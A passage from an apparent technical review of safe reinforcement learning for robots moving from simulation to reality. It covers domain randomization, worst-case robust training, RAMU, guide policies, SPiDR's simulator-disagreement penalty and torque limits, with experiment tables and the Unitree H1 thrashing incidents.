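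| α | The fraction of a tilt error that remains after one step, between 0 and 1 |
| β | How much new error results when the policy changes its command |
| D | A limit on the total expected change in the command over the whole flight |

The proof adds up errors much as the simulation lemma does. The initial error shrinks by a factor of α at each step, so it adds up to at most e<sub>0</sub>/(1 − α) over the flight. Each change of command creates a new error that shrinks in the same way, and these errors add up to at most βD/(1 − α). L converts the total tilt error into a difference in probability, which the proof subtracts from the policy's probability of being safe in the simplified model.

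As an invented example, let δ be 0.025, L 0.1, e<sub>0</sub> zero, β 0.5 and D 2. If half of any tilt error remains after each step (α = 0.5), the drone stays safe with a probability of at least 77.5 percent. If nine tenths remain (α = 0.9), the formula gives a lower bound of −2.5 percent, which is no use to an engineer because no probability is negative. D also tends to grow with the length of the flight. A policy that changes its command by 0.05 at every step reaches D = 2 after 40 steps and D = 10 after 200.

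To test the idea, Rabiei and colleagues ran the same policy on top of many versions of the inner controller. They varied its natural frequency, which determines how fast it reacts, from 2 to 12 radians per second, and its damping ratio, which determines how quickly it stops oscillating, from 0.2 to 1.0. For each setting they ran 100 flights from different starting positions and velocities. Violations occurred only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped, with a natural frequency of 5 radians per second or less and a damping ratio of 0.6 or less. The tilt errors were also largest in this range.

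The "real" drone in this test was also a simulation. It had the same mass as the drone in training and no wind or sensor errors, so the two models differed only in the lag in tilt. Zero violations in 100 flights is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3 percent, slightly more than the 2.5 percent that δ allows.

The experiment supports the direction of the bound more than the bound itself. Rabiei and colleagues do not report values of L, α, β or D for the drone, so the results can't be compared with a predicted probability. Their equations for the drone also contain no random noise. Without noise, even a tiny tilt error makes the total variation distance 1, so no finite L would satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also needs the expected number of unsafe steps in a flight to be at most 0.025, but the training algorithm applied that limit to the slightly discounted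 average per step. In a flight of 200 steps, that would allow up to about five unsafe steps on average.

The study shows that a policy's safety can depend on a component outside the policy. Replacing a fast inner controller with a slow, poorly damped one could make the drone unsafe even if the neural network's weights stayed the same.

### Two robots that thrashed

Two widely reported incidents in 2025 involved the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot that stands 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms. New Atlas gives its joint torque as up to 360 newton-metres, enough to injure someone seriously. Videos of both incidents show the robot flailing while hanging from a support, but the evidence about the cause differs.

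The clearer case happened in July at REK, a company developing fighting robots that people control through virtual-reality headsets. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the robot swung about until the whole apparatus crashed to the ground, narrowly missing technicians. Cix Liv of REK, who posted the video, blamed human error: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." Liv was there, but Ngo cites no logs or outside investigation, and notes that nobody had independently verified the video, which some viewers suspected was a publicity stunt. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) also records the damage and the near miss, but its summary is AI-generated and adds no evidence of the cause.

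Liv did not describe the mechanism in more detail, but the policy may have learned to balance by pushing against the floor. With no floor under the robot's feet, a push would not correct its tilt as it did in training, and the policy might respond with larger and larger movements. That difference in the effect of a push would be a dynamics mismatch.

The earlier video, which spread in May, shows what appears to be an H1 in a Chinese factory. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, the robot was hanging from a frame for testing when it began moving violently, and engineers switched it off before it hurt anyone. Heise could not identify the factory, and TechSpot said the video was undated and the cause unclear.

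Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* presents a cause as settled, citing unnamed engineers and experts. It says the balance software did not account for a safety tether attached to the robot's head and registered the tether's pull as a constant fall. That is physically plausible, and it would mean that the safety tether caused the accident. But New Atlas, which knew of a technical explanation in circulation, had not received confirmation of it from Unitree. The reports also do not establish whether the factory robot was running a learned policy.

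## Does training in many varied simulations make the first run safe?

Engineers rarely know exactly how the real environment will differ from their simulator, so they often train one policy in thousands of slightly different simulators, a technique called domain randomization. For the wheeled robot that brakes 40 centimetres from a person, a team would list the properties it is unsure of, such as the floor's friction, the robot's mass and the delay in its motors, and choose a range for each, perhaps 0.4 to 0.8 for the coefficient of friction. At the start of every training episode, the program sets the simulator to a random value from each range. The policy usually has no access to these values, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward on average over many draws. Braking late fails on slippery floors, so training favors a policy that brakes earlier or reacts when the robot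 slows less than expected.

The simulator therefore doesn't have to match reality. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the aim is to vary the simulated conditions so widely that the real ones are a special case. The method needs no data from the real robot, and extra simulated episodes are easy to generate. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls this method the dominant way to deal with the sim-to-real gap.

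### How reliably it works

According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), Sadeghi and Levine used domain randomization for real-world navigation in 2017, and other researchers popularized it for robot arms. One grasping network from this line of work succeeded with 92 percent of unfamiliar objects in simulation and in 80 percent of real attempts. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes a later version, automatic domain randomization, which makes the simulations harder as the policy improves, removing the need to tune the randomization ranges by hand. Other versions adjust the ranges using data from the real robot. This can improve the next policy, but collecting the data requires running an earlier policy on the robot without the benefit of that adjustment.

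Jin and colleagues ran more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms to see which kinds of variation in simulated training help. They used a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements, and trained it to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five tasks. Without randomization, the real arms succeeded in about 7 percent of trials, averaged over the tasks. Varying the background, lighting, clutter, camera position and table height raised this to 38 percent. Camera position and table height generally mattered more than appearance. A version also trained by reinforcement learning in randomized simulators reached 43 percent, ranging from 16 percent for hitting a block with a hammer to 65 percent for stacking bowls.

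Varying the simulations more widely does not always help. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best model put a banana on a plate in 1 of 10 real trials when the objects' positions did not vary in training, 5 of 10 when they varied over a 20-centimetre range, and 4 of 10 when they varied over a 30-centimetre range. The drop from 5 to 4 is a single trial, and the number of demonstrations grew with the range, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of the best width.

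These studies measure how often a policy succeeds, which is a poor guide to how much harm its failures cause. An arm that misses a banana does no damage, but a robot that falls into a gap may break. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot to ride through a slalom, jump a 1.2-metre gap and land on a staircase. It succeeded in 99 percent of simulated runs and 8 of 10 real ones. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because with a real failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of two or more failures in ten runs would be only about 0.4 percent.

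Earlier in development, the robot had failed in ways that never occurred in simulation. When it rode too slowly over the ramp, its rear wheel hit the front edge of the stairs. This worked in the simulator, but it burst the real robot's tyres and broke its rims and even carbon frames. Jenelten and colleagues spent several months adjusting the randomization and the track so that the policy was cautious enough to avoid such failures but still bold enough to finish. The eight successes came on the final test day, after the team had learned from those accidents, so they are weak evidence of how safe an untested policy would have been.

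Data aimed at known failures can also work better than random variation. *Fail2Progress* (2025) generated training data targeting the robot's past failures and reached an average success rate of 86 percent, compared with 48 percent for domain randomization. But a team can use such a method only after the robot has failed.

### The tenth world

Suppose a team trains a policy in ten equally likely simulated worlds, with a cost limit of 25. The policy has an expected cost of 0 in nine of them and 100 in the tenth. Its average cost across the ten worlds is 10, so it meets the limit. If the real environment resembles the tenth world, the policy's expected cost there is four times the limit.

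Domain randomization can even encourage this result. Training tends to use up the whole cost limit when riskier behavior earns more reward, which here could push the cost in the tenth world as high as 250. The harm would also recur, because if the warehouse floor is slippery, it will probably be slippery in every episode. The one-in-ten chance describes the team's uncertainty about which world is real.

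Reality may also lie outside all the simulated worlds. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by changing the physics after training. For a simulated two-legged walker, they trained one set of policies on torsos of different lengths and another on floors of different friction, then tested both sets on torsos of different lengths. Across all their tasks, 76 percent of policies stayed within the safety limit when training had varied the same property as the test, even though it had covered only the middle half of the test range. When training had varied a different property, only 55 percent did, barely more than the 51 percent for policies trained without any variation. In a case constructed by As and colleagues, domain randomization chooses an unsafe policy even though every simulator is arbitrarily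 close to reality.

A team can only randomize the differences it has thought of. In *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Knight and Achiam (2020) ran an early test of whether a policy would keep to its safety constraint among new kinds of obstacle. They trained simulated robots to travel down a hallway without touching the walls in their way, and varied the walls' positions between episodes. They then replaced the walls with poles or with simulated people who moved according to recordings of human motion. One robot, Point, could steer directly, while the four-legged Doggo had to learn to walk. Both detected obstacles with a depth camera. Training limited the safety cost to 0.01 per step, or 10 in a full 1,000-step episode.

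| Robot and new obstacle | Cost with no further training | Cost after training there from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Point, people | 5.5 | 16 |
| Doggo, poles | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Doggo, people | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Three of the four transfers had costs under 10, including both with moving people, which looked like the harder problem. (The cost counted only the first contact with each person, because people could fall on the robot.) The fourth had a cost of 1,000, the same as touching a pole at every step. Knight and Achiam had pointed out that a robot that had never seen a round object could get stuck between poles. A team that saw only the other three results would have had no reason to expect this one.

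The simulated robots' policy also received its latest reward and cost as inputs, so it could step back after a bump without any change to its weights. A real robot could do the same only if it could sense contact, which it might not be able to do.

### Training for the worst world

A stricter approach is to require the policy to keep to the limit in every world the team considers possible. The standard model is the robust constrained Markov decision process, or robust CMDP. It replaces the single environment with an uncertainty set, written 𝒫, that contains all the ways the team thinks the real environment might behave. For each member p of the set, a policy π has an expected reward J<sub>r</sub>(p, π) and an expected cost J<sub>c</sub>(p, π). The problem becomes

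$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P} J_r(p,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P} J_c(p,\pi)\le d .$$

The policy should maximize its reward in the world where its reward is lowest, while keeping its cost within the limit in the world where its cost is highest. If the uncertainty set is the ten worlds, the highest cost is 100, so the policy fails.

The world with the lowest reward and the world with the highest cost are often different. A delivery robot may earn least on thick carpet, where it moves slowly, and do most harm on a wet floor, where it cannot stop. An algorithm that trained only on the carpet would miss the danger. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) therefore train one neural network to look for changes that reduce reward and another for changes that increase cost.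 They note that a designer who cares only about robust safety can keep the ordinary reward and use the worst case only for cost.

If the real environment is in the set and the algorithm finds the worst case, this solves the first-run problem for expected cost, but it makes the policy cautious. Suppose the wheeled robot must be able to stop within 40 centimetres. If the lowest coefficient of friction in the set is 0.6, it can travel at up to 2.2 metres per second. If the set includes a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.3, the top speed falls to 1.5, and if it includes ice at 0.1, to 0.9. The robot then has to drive slowly in a warehouse that may never have ice, but if the team leaves ice out of the set, the guarantee does not cover it.

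A common mathematical assumption can add to this caution. Most methods use a "rectangular" uncertainty set, in which the worst case can differ for each combination of state and action. This makes the problem tractable, because the algorithm can find the worst next step for each combination separately. But it also allows implausible worlds, such as a floor that is slippery whenever the robot brakes and sticky whenever it tries to swerve.

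Training against the worst world also takes more computation, because the worst world depends on the policy and the algorithm has to search for it again as the policy changes. Researchers approximate the search by training in several simulators and concentrating on the worst, or by training an adversary, a second policy that sometimes takes control and tries to cause harm. An adversary can make training dangerous if part of it happens on real hardware. In Queeney and colleagues' four-legged robot tasks, policies trained with an adversary had almost no safety cost when they later ran alone, but the highest total safety cost during training.

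### Between the average and the worst

Queeney and Benosman propose a compromise called risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU), which collects data in one environment and calculates what might have happened in others. Suppose the robot rolled forward 10 centimetres in one step. The algorithm creates five alternative outcomes by stretching or shrinking that movement by a random amount of up to 20 percent, to between 8 and 12 centimetres. A neural network predicts the future cost from each of the five positions.

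The algorithm then sorts the predictions from worst to best and combines them with unequal weights. The weights come from a formula known as the Wang transform. With n outcomes, the i-th worst has the weight

$$w_i=g\!\left(\tfrac{i}{n}\right)-g\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\right),\qquad g(u)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)+\eta\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and η sets the degree of caution. At η = 0, every outcome has the same weight. Queeney and Benosman used η = 0.75, which gives the five outcomes weights of about 46, 23, 15, 10 and 6 percent. The algorithm treats reward in the same way, with the largest weight on the lowest prediction.

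Applied to the ten worlds, this formula would give the worst one a weight of about 30 percent. The weighted cost would be 30, so the policy would fail the limit of 25. But if the tenth world had a cost of 80, the weighted cost would be 24 and the policy would pass, despite costing more than three times the limit there. (RAMU applies its weights at every step, and not once to the total as here, so the example shows only the principle.)

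Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU is equivalent to guarding against the worst in a set of probability distributions over environments, although the algorithm never has to search for that worst case. The guarantee depends on the distribution and level of caution that the designer chooses, which Queeney and Benosman list as a limitation.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks, in which a cart had to swing up a pole or a two-legged or four-legged robot had to walk or run. The cost limit was 100 over 1,000 steps. After training, they changed the pole's length, the two-legged robot's torso length or the four-legged robot's torso density. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues used the same tests, so one table shows the results of both studies. It gives reward and cost relative to ordinary safe training in one simulator.

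| Training method | Policies within the cost limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization of the wrong property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization of the right property | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary in control 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
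| Worst-case changes found by neural networks | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary in control 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Most of RAMU's improvement came from considering alternative outcomes, which raised the share of safe policies from 51 to 74 percent. Weighting those outcomes unequally added another 6 points. Domain randomization of the right property earned the most reward, as expected from a method that optimises the average. The strongest adversary produced the safest policies but the lowest reward, and 12 percent of its results still broke the limit in tests that changed one property of a simulator.

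### A guide that learns safety before the task

Yang and colleagues separate learning to be safe from learning the task. They first train a guide in a simulator that reports safety costs but gives no task reward. The guide earns reward only for the distance it moves at each step and for varying its actions, while staying within a limit on those costs. Once the task is known, a new student policy learns it in the target environment. In every episode, the student acts until the first unsafe event, and then the guide takes over until the end. The student also earns reward for actions the guide would likely choose, and this reward counts for more when the student is exceeding the cost limit.

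Yang and colleagues tested the guide-and-student method on small simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. They compared it with two standard safe-learning algorithms, SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, each starting either from scratch or from a policy that had already practised exploring safely. They also tested EGPO, which used an expert already trained on the target task. Only EGPO and the guide-and-student method stayed within the limit throughout training. Starting from a pretrained policy was not enough, because training on the new reward could undo what the policy had learned about safety. When the guide chose every action, the robot was safe but the student did not learn to do the task well.

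On the first run, this result depends on a limit that allows a few unsafe steps, because the guide takes over only after an unsafe step has occurred. The teacher in Huang and colleagues' highway study works the same way.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a policy that is safe in the source environment is safe in the target environment, provided that everything relevant to safety works the same way in both. Their experiments added a goal without changing the physics, so neither the proof nor the experiments cover the sim-to-real gap.

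Zubia and colleagues drop that assumption and make the guide more robust by disturbing its actions during training. Disturbed actions can stand in for changed physics because a heavier robot, for instance, speeds up less at full throttle, much as if the command had been reduced. With a disturbance strength of 0.23, for example, the robot carries out 77 percent of the guide's action plus 23 percent of either random noise or an action chosen by an adversary that tries to raise the cost. As a third option, they rewarded the guide for acting more randomly.

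Their theorem has four conditions:

- The two environments allow the same actions.
- The guide can translate what it observes in the target environment into terms it knows, without losing information about safety.
- The possible target environments differ from one another by a limited amount.
- The target's cost limit is no stricter than the source's.

Under these conditions, there is some distance δ such that any policy safe in every environment within δ of the source is also safe in every possible target environment. The proof sets δ to the distance from the source to the farthest target, so every target is within δ of the source.

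The theorem therefore gives a reason to make guides more robust, but a team can't use it to decide when to stop, because calculating δ requires knowing how different the real environment could be. Researchers can convert the strength of a disturbance into a value of δ only in special cases, so Zubia and colleagues chose strengths by experiment. They also acknowledge that if δ is too large, there may be no policy that is safe over the whole range.

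They trained guides for a small simulated robot in three environments and tested each guide with 64 combinations of mass and friction, ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original values. The table shows the expected cost in the worst combination, using the best of six strengths for each type of disturbance.

| Environment | Cost limit | No disturbance | Random disturbance | Adversarial disturbance |
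|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 5 | 805 | 2.3 | 38.5 |
| 5 hazards | 8 | 863 | 91.3 | 211 |
| 8 hazards and 8 vases | 25 | 537 | 89.7 | 166 |

Disturbances greatly reduced the worst cost, but brought it under the limit only in the easiest environment. The effect of their strength was also hard to predict. In the third environment, random noise at a strength of 0.29 produced a worst cost of 859, higher than with no disturbance. Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of guides and warn against using these figures to choose the best strength.

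A robust guide did not always make the first episode safe when it was paired with a student. In the easiest environment, the guide trained with noise at 0.29 had a worst cost of only 3.2 when it acted alone. When it was paired with a new student that chose its actions partly at random, the first episode under the worst physics had a cost 195 percent higher than that of a learner starting from scratch. With a student whose policy was deterministic apart from added noise, the cost was 63 percent lower. Every guide that Zubia and colleagues paired with the partly random student did worse than learning from scratch under its worst physics. Picking the worst of 64 noisy measurements exaggerates such results, but the average over the worst tenth of conditions was also worse in every case. This is probably because the student acts first, and the guide has to take over from wherever the student has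 left the robot.

Zubia and colleagues reported that one robust guide gave nearly complete protection in the environment with five hazards, but this result came from a single combination of high mass and low friction, which they had picked because it was the hardest for the guides on average. Over all 64 combinations, guides trained the same way reduced the partly random student's first-episode cost by 64 percent on average, but in the worst combination they raised it by 86 percent.

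## Does it help to avoid situations where simulations disagree?

Adversaries and random disturbances make training harsher everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate. SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), which As and colleagues tried on a race car and a four-legged robot, adds caution only where randomized simulators predict different outcomes. Suppose a robot brakes hard, and half of the simulators predict that it will stop in time while the other half predict that it will slide on. SPiDR adds a safety penalty to that step even if nothing unsafe happens in the simulator the policy is running in. Over many episodes, the policy learns to avoid such situations.

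### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated one

As and colleagues use a version of the simulation lemma that replaces total variation distance with the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart two outcomes are. If a simulator and reality each produce one definite next state, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between those two states. If the outcomes are random, one can picture each set of probabilities as a heap of sand spread over the possible states. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other.

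The bound also requires a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how quickly the expected future cost can change between nearby states. If moving a robot by 1 centimetre never changes its expected future cost by more than 2, L is 2 per centimetre. L may be small for a robot on an open floor, but it is very large beside a staircase, where moving one centimetre can determine whether the robot falls.

With the discounting written out step by step, the bound is

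$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big]\;+\;\gamma L\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, W_\xi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here ξ stands for the randomly drawn physical parameters of one simulator, and J<sub>c</sub><sup>ξ</sup>(π) is the policy's expected cost in that simulator. W<sub>ξ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) is the Wasserstein distance between the next states that this simulator and reality would produce after action a<sub>t</sub> in state s<sub>t</sub>. The first term on the right is the average cost that domain randomization keeps under the limit. The second term sums this distance along the policy's path through the simulator, and L converts it into cost. A policy can keep the second term small by staying where the simulators are accurate.

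Domain randomization fails in the case that As and colleagues constructed because it ignores the second term. A robot takes one action and then stays forever in one of two states, which are a distance of 1 apart. One state brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other brings neither. Suppose, for example, that in every simulator the first action leads to the costly state 51 percent of the time and the second action 50 percent, while in reality both figures are one percentage point higher. With γ = 0.99, reaching the costly state costs 99 in total. Let the cost limit be 50.49. The first action's simulated cost just meets the limit, and training chooses it because it earns more reward. Its real cost is 51.48, which exceeds the limit, while the second action would have stayed within it.

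The bound gives the right answer here. In reality, 1 percent of the probability moves a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. The expected future cost is 100 in one state and 0 in the other, so L is 100. The second term is 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.99, which is the amount by which the simulators underestimate the cost.

### Measuring disagreement instead

Nobody can calculate the Wasserstein distance to reality without data from reality, and L is usually unknown too. SPiDR replaces both with something a computer can measure in simulation. It takes an ensemble of n simulators with different physical parameters, starts them all in the same state with the same action, and records how widely their predictions of the next state are spread. The cost used in training becomes

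$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\, v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),$$

where s′<sub>i,j</sub> is the j-th number in the next state that simulator i predicts, such as a position or a speed, and Var is the variance of the n predictions. The constant λ sets how much the disagreement counts. On their conference poster, As and colleagues call ensemble disagreement "a good heuristic" for the unknown distance.

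In an invented example, a wheeled robot moving at 2 metres per second brakes as hard as it can for a tenth of a second. Four simulators have floors with different friction, and predict speeds of 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5 metres per second at the end of the step. The variance of these speeds is 0.0125. The predicted positions differ by at most 1.5 centimetres, which adds only about 0.00003 to the variance. If λ is 40, the penalty is 0.5, half that of an unsafe step with a cost of 1, and five such steps would add 2.5 to the cost of the episode. If the robot braked gently instead, all four floors would have enough grip, every simulator would predict 1.9 metres per second, and the penalty would be zero. So even if neither policy touches anybody, one that brakes early and gently has a lower penalized cost than one that brakes late and hard.

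The measure also depends on units. Measured in centimetres, the same disagreement about position would have a variance of about 0.3 and far outweigh the disagreement about speed.

Training works as in domain randomization, except that each simulator has its own ensemble of n further simulators. At every step the policy chooses an action, and the main simulator returns the next state, the reward and the ordinary cost. Each ensemble member then simulates one step from the same starting state. The program adds λ times the variance of the ensemble's predictions to the cost, stores the result, discards the predictions and continues from the main simulator's next state. A standard algorithm for CMDPs then updates the policy from the stored data, keeping the average total of the penalized cost under the limit d. The robot doesn't need the ensemble after training.

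The ensemble can be small. As and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 128 on three simulated walking and running tasks, and every size from 8 upwards kept the policy within the safety limit. With a single simulator, there is no disagreement to measure, so the method reduces to domain randomization. Training with ensembles of up to 32 took only slightly longer than training without the penalty. For policies that use camera images, they measured disagreement in the simulator's underlying physical state rather than in the images.

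### A race car and a robot dog

The remote-controlled car had to reach a goal among tyre obstacles. While it was in contact with an obstacle, the cost at each step was the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash counted for more than a gentle bump. Each step outside the arena added a cost of 1. As and colleagues trained the policies purely in simulation and ran each of them five times on the real car. SPiDR kept to the cost limit, and domain randomization did not. SPiDR also did better at the task itself. The domain-randomized policies often overshot the goal, and SPiDR's slower driving prevented this.

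Training with a stricter limit is a simpler way to add caution, and As and colleagues tried it on the same car. They lowered the limit used in simulation to 7.5 and then to 0. Both changes reduced the real cost, but neither brought it under the original limit. The limit of 0 failed partly because the algorithm never found a policy with zero cost, even in simulation. As and colleagues also object to the approach because a stricter limit requires the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

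In a simulated version of the race car, widening the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't stop the domain-randomized policy from breaking the limit either.

The second robot was a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped that had to follow commands to walk forwards, sideways or in a turn. Its legs can strike each other if the joints move too far, which can damage the robot or make it fall. The cost was therefore 1 at every time step when any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. As and colleagues ran each policy through ten trials with the same sequences of commands. Again, only SPiDR met the limit on the hardware, and the result was the same when they switched to a different learning algorithm.

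As and colleagues also ran RAMU on the Go1. It followed the commands in 12 percent of its trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. This is weaker evidence against RAMU than it looks, because RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings. As and colleagues think it might transfer better if combined with domain randomization.

These are few trials for a method that limits only the expected cost. A car that crashes hard in one run out of ten has a 59 percent chance of getting through five trials without one.

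### Tests in simulation

In simulation, which allows many more runs, As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six tasks where the test simulator differed from the training simulators in ways that training had not covered. SPiDR kept to the cost limit in all six. It was the only method to do so on the simulated race car, but RAMU performed about as well on the four tasks from a standard robotics benchmark.

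Han and Feng (2026) provide an outside test in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*. In their first task, PointGoal2, a simulated robot drives to a goal among hazards and loose vases. In the second, an automated car follows a car with a human driver. Han and Feng trained each method in 2,048 simulated environments and tested it in 64 new ones, some of them well outside the training range. The table gives average results in the new environments. The last row is their own method, which starts cautiously and relaxes as it gathers data about the environment.

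| Method | PointGoal2 cost (limit 10) | PointGoal2 reward | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Adversarial training | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Han and Feng's method | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 365 |

SPiDR came much closer to the limit than the other methods that did not adapt, but it still exceeded the limit slightly in PointGoal2, by 1.2. In their version of the same task, As and colleagues had found it safe. The excess is smaller than the spread Han and Feng report (1.65), so it could be noise. A larger λ might have removed the excess, but a team preparing a first run would have had no test result showing that they needed one.

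The table also shows that the caution reduced reward. In PointGoal2, SPiDR earned about half as much reward as domain randomization, and in the driving task about 70 percent as much, although the driving rewards varied widely. Han and Feng observed that the robot sometimes avoided cost by stopping. As and colleagues report only limited losses in their own tests, but they acknowledge that the penalty can keep a policy away from places that are safe and rewarding in reality but uncertain in simulation.

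### When every simulator is wrong in the same way

When simulators disagree, at least some of them are wrong, but simulators built from the same code can also agree on a wrong prediction because they share its mistakes. For example, randomized copies of the robotic fish's simulator could all predict the same wrong thrust. The variance would then be zero, and so would the penalty, however large λ is. Adding more copies to the ensemble wouldn't help, because each would have the same flaw.

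The two-state example is a case of this, because all its simulators are identical. The variance there comes entirely from chance. The robot ends up in each state about half the time, so the variance is about 0.25 for both actions. The penalty therefore makes the safe and unsafe actions look worse by about the same amount, which works only if λ is almost exactly 4. If λ is smaller, the policy still takes the unsafe action some of the time, and if it is larger, no policy meets the penalized limit.

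As and colleagues prove that the true Wasserstein distance is, with high probability, at most a constant times v plus some error terms. But their assumptions exclude the worst flaws the simulators could share. The proof requires reality to be statistically close to the randomized simulators taken together, so it doesn't cover a real outcome that none of them could produce. It also requires the simulators' predictions to differ by some minimum amount in every situation, because variance is a squared distance. If the disagreement halves, the variance falls to a quarter, so a λ that is large enough for big disagreements may be too small for little ones. As and colleagues consider this second assumption mild because real systems are noisy, but the variance comes from the simulators, many of which have no noise.

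Two further conditions limit how far the theory applies to actual robots. The error terms grow with the number of possible states, so they give no usable figure for a robot whose joints can take any angle. The bound also requires a finite L, which strictly doesn't exist for the cost in the Go1 experiment, because that cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses a threshold.

The experiments are better evidence than the proof about flaws shared by all the training simulators, because several of the tests included such a flaw. In a task where a cart swings up a pole, the training simulators differed only in motor strength, but the test also changed the pole's length. In the simulated race car task, the test simulator modelled the forces between tyre and ground, but none of the training simulators did. SPiDR met the limit in both tasks.

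A likely reason is that the same kind of behavior exposed both errors. As and colleagues mapped the disagreement for the cart and pole and found that it grew with the force of the motor command. Whenever the motor was pushing, the disagreement was highest with the pole nearly upright, where the pole is least stable. Discouraging hard pushes there also helps if the pole is longer than expected. A car that drives slowly because its simulators disagree about the throttle will also skid less. On the Go1, As and colleagues found that disagreement spiked when the robot stumbled or flipped, when many things can go wrong at once.

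This protection depends on luck or good judgment in choosing what to randomize. Suppose a team varies only the motors of a delivery robot, and no simulator includes the gaps that glass leaves in a depth camera's image. The robot can approach a glass door at a steady, moderate speed for which all the simulators predict nearly the same outcome, and the penalty won't slow it down. Like the simulation lemma, SPiDR's bound leaves out any harm that isn't included in the simulated cost. It also doesn't cover faulty sensors.

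### How large should the penalty be?

The first run is safe only if λ is large enough, and a team can't confirm that it is without real data. A good value for one task is a poor guide to the right value for another. On the race car, As and colleagues used values of 45 to 65, but 0.6 was enough for a simulated cart balancing a pole. Tangri and Calliess, who also found SPiDR safe in simulated tests, had to tune the penalty for each environment.

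To choose λ, As and colleagues recommend first measuring the typical size of v during training, then considering values of λ that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, assuming that an unsafe step costs about 1. They recommend starting on the real robot with a policy trained with the largest of these values, then lowering λ step by step until the real cost is close to the limit.

The starting point is very cautious because a step with typical disagreement counts roughly as much as an unsafe one. The policy therefore has to find behavior on which the simulators agree much more closely than usual. As and colleagues report that with a large enough initial value, the first deployment was safe on both robots. They also tested nine values of λ on the balancing task, with several sizes of motor mismatch. A value of 0.6 lowered the reward somewhat but met the limit at every mismatch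 size, which suggests that a team doesn't have to set λ exactly.

But "large enough" still depends on what the team already knows about its simulator's accuracy. The rule for choosing the range uses only simulated quantities, so it would give the same λ for a good simulator and a bad one that produced the same disagreement. Each later reduction in λ also carries a risk, because it produces a new policy that has its own first run and operates closer to the limit. If the team lowers λ too far, it finds out from a violation on the real robot.

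A team could instead keep the cautious policy and learn from real data in a more controlled way. Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR to train the cautious policy that their learning agent falls back on. In their simulated tests, the agent reached nearly the best possible performance without breaking the limit while it learned. In the navigation tasks, the two simulations differed in motor strength, which a team would probably have thought to randomize.

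## Can the damage be limited however badly the policy behaves?

SPiDR and the other training methods aim for a policy that behaves well on its first run, and each depends on some knowledge of how the simulator might be wrong. Held and colleagues instead assumed that the policy might behave badly at first, so they limited how hard the robot could push until the policy's record in the new environment justified raising the limit. Their PR2, a two-armed research robot, had to swirl a cup in a horizontal circle without spilling the contents. Twenty times a second, the policy chose a torque, or turning force, for each of the seven joints in the left arm. If a torque was above the current limit, the software applied the limit instead.

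### A bound that holds for any policy

In this task, a time step is unsafe if the cup tilts beyond a set angle. The unsafety rate, p, is the share of steps on which that happens. Held and colleagues assume that the robot can do damage only on unsafe steps. If d<sub>max</sub> is the most damage it can do on one of them, the expected damage per step is at most p × d<sub>max</sub>. They also assume that d<sub>max</sub> is proportional to the torque limit T, so that d<sub>max</sub> = αT for some constant α. Dividing the tolerable damage by α gives a damage limit in units of torque, D<sub>safe</sub>, and the requirement becomes

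$$p\,T\le D_{\text{safe}} .$$

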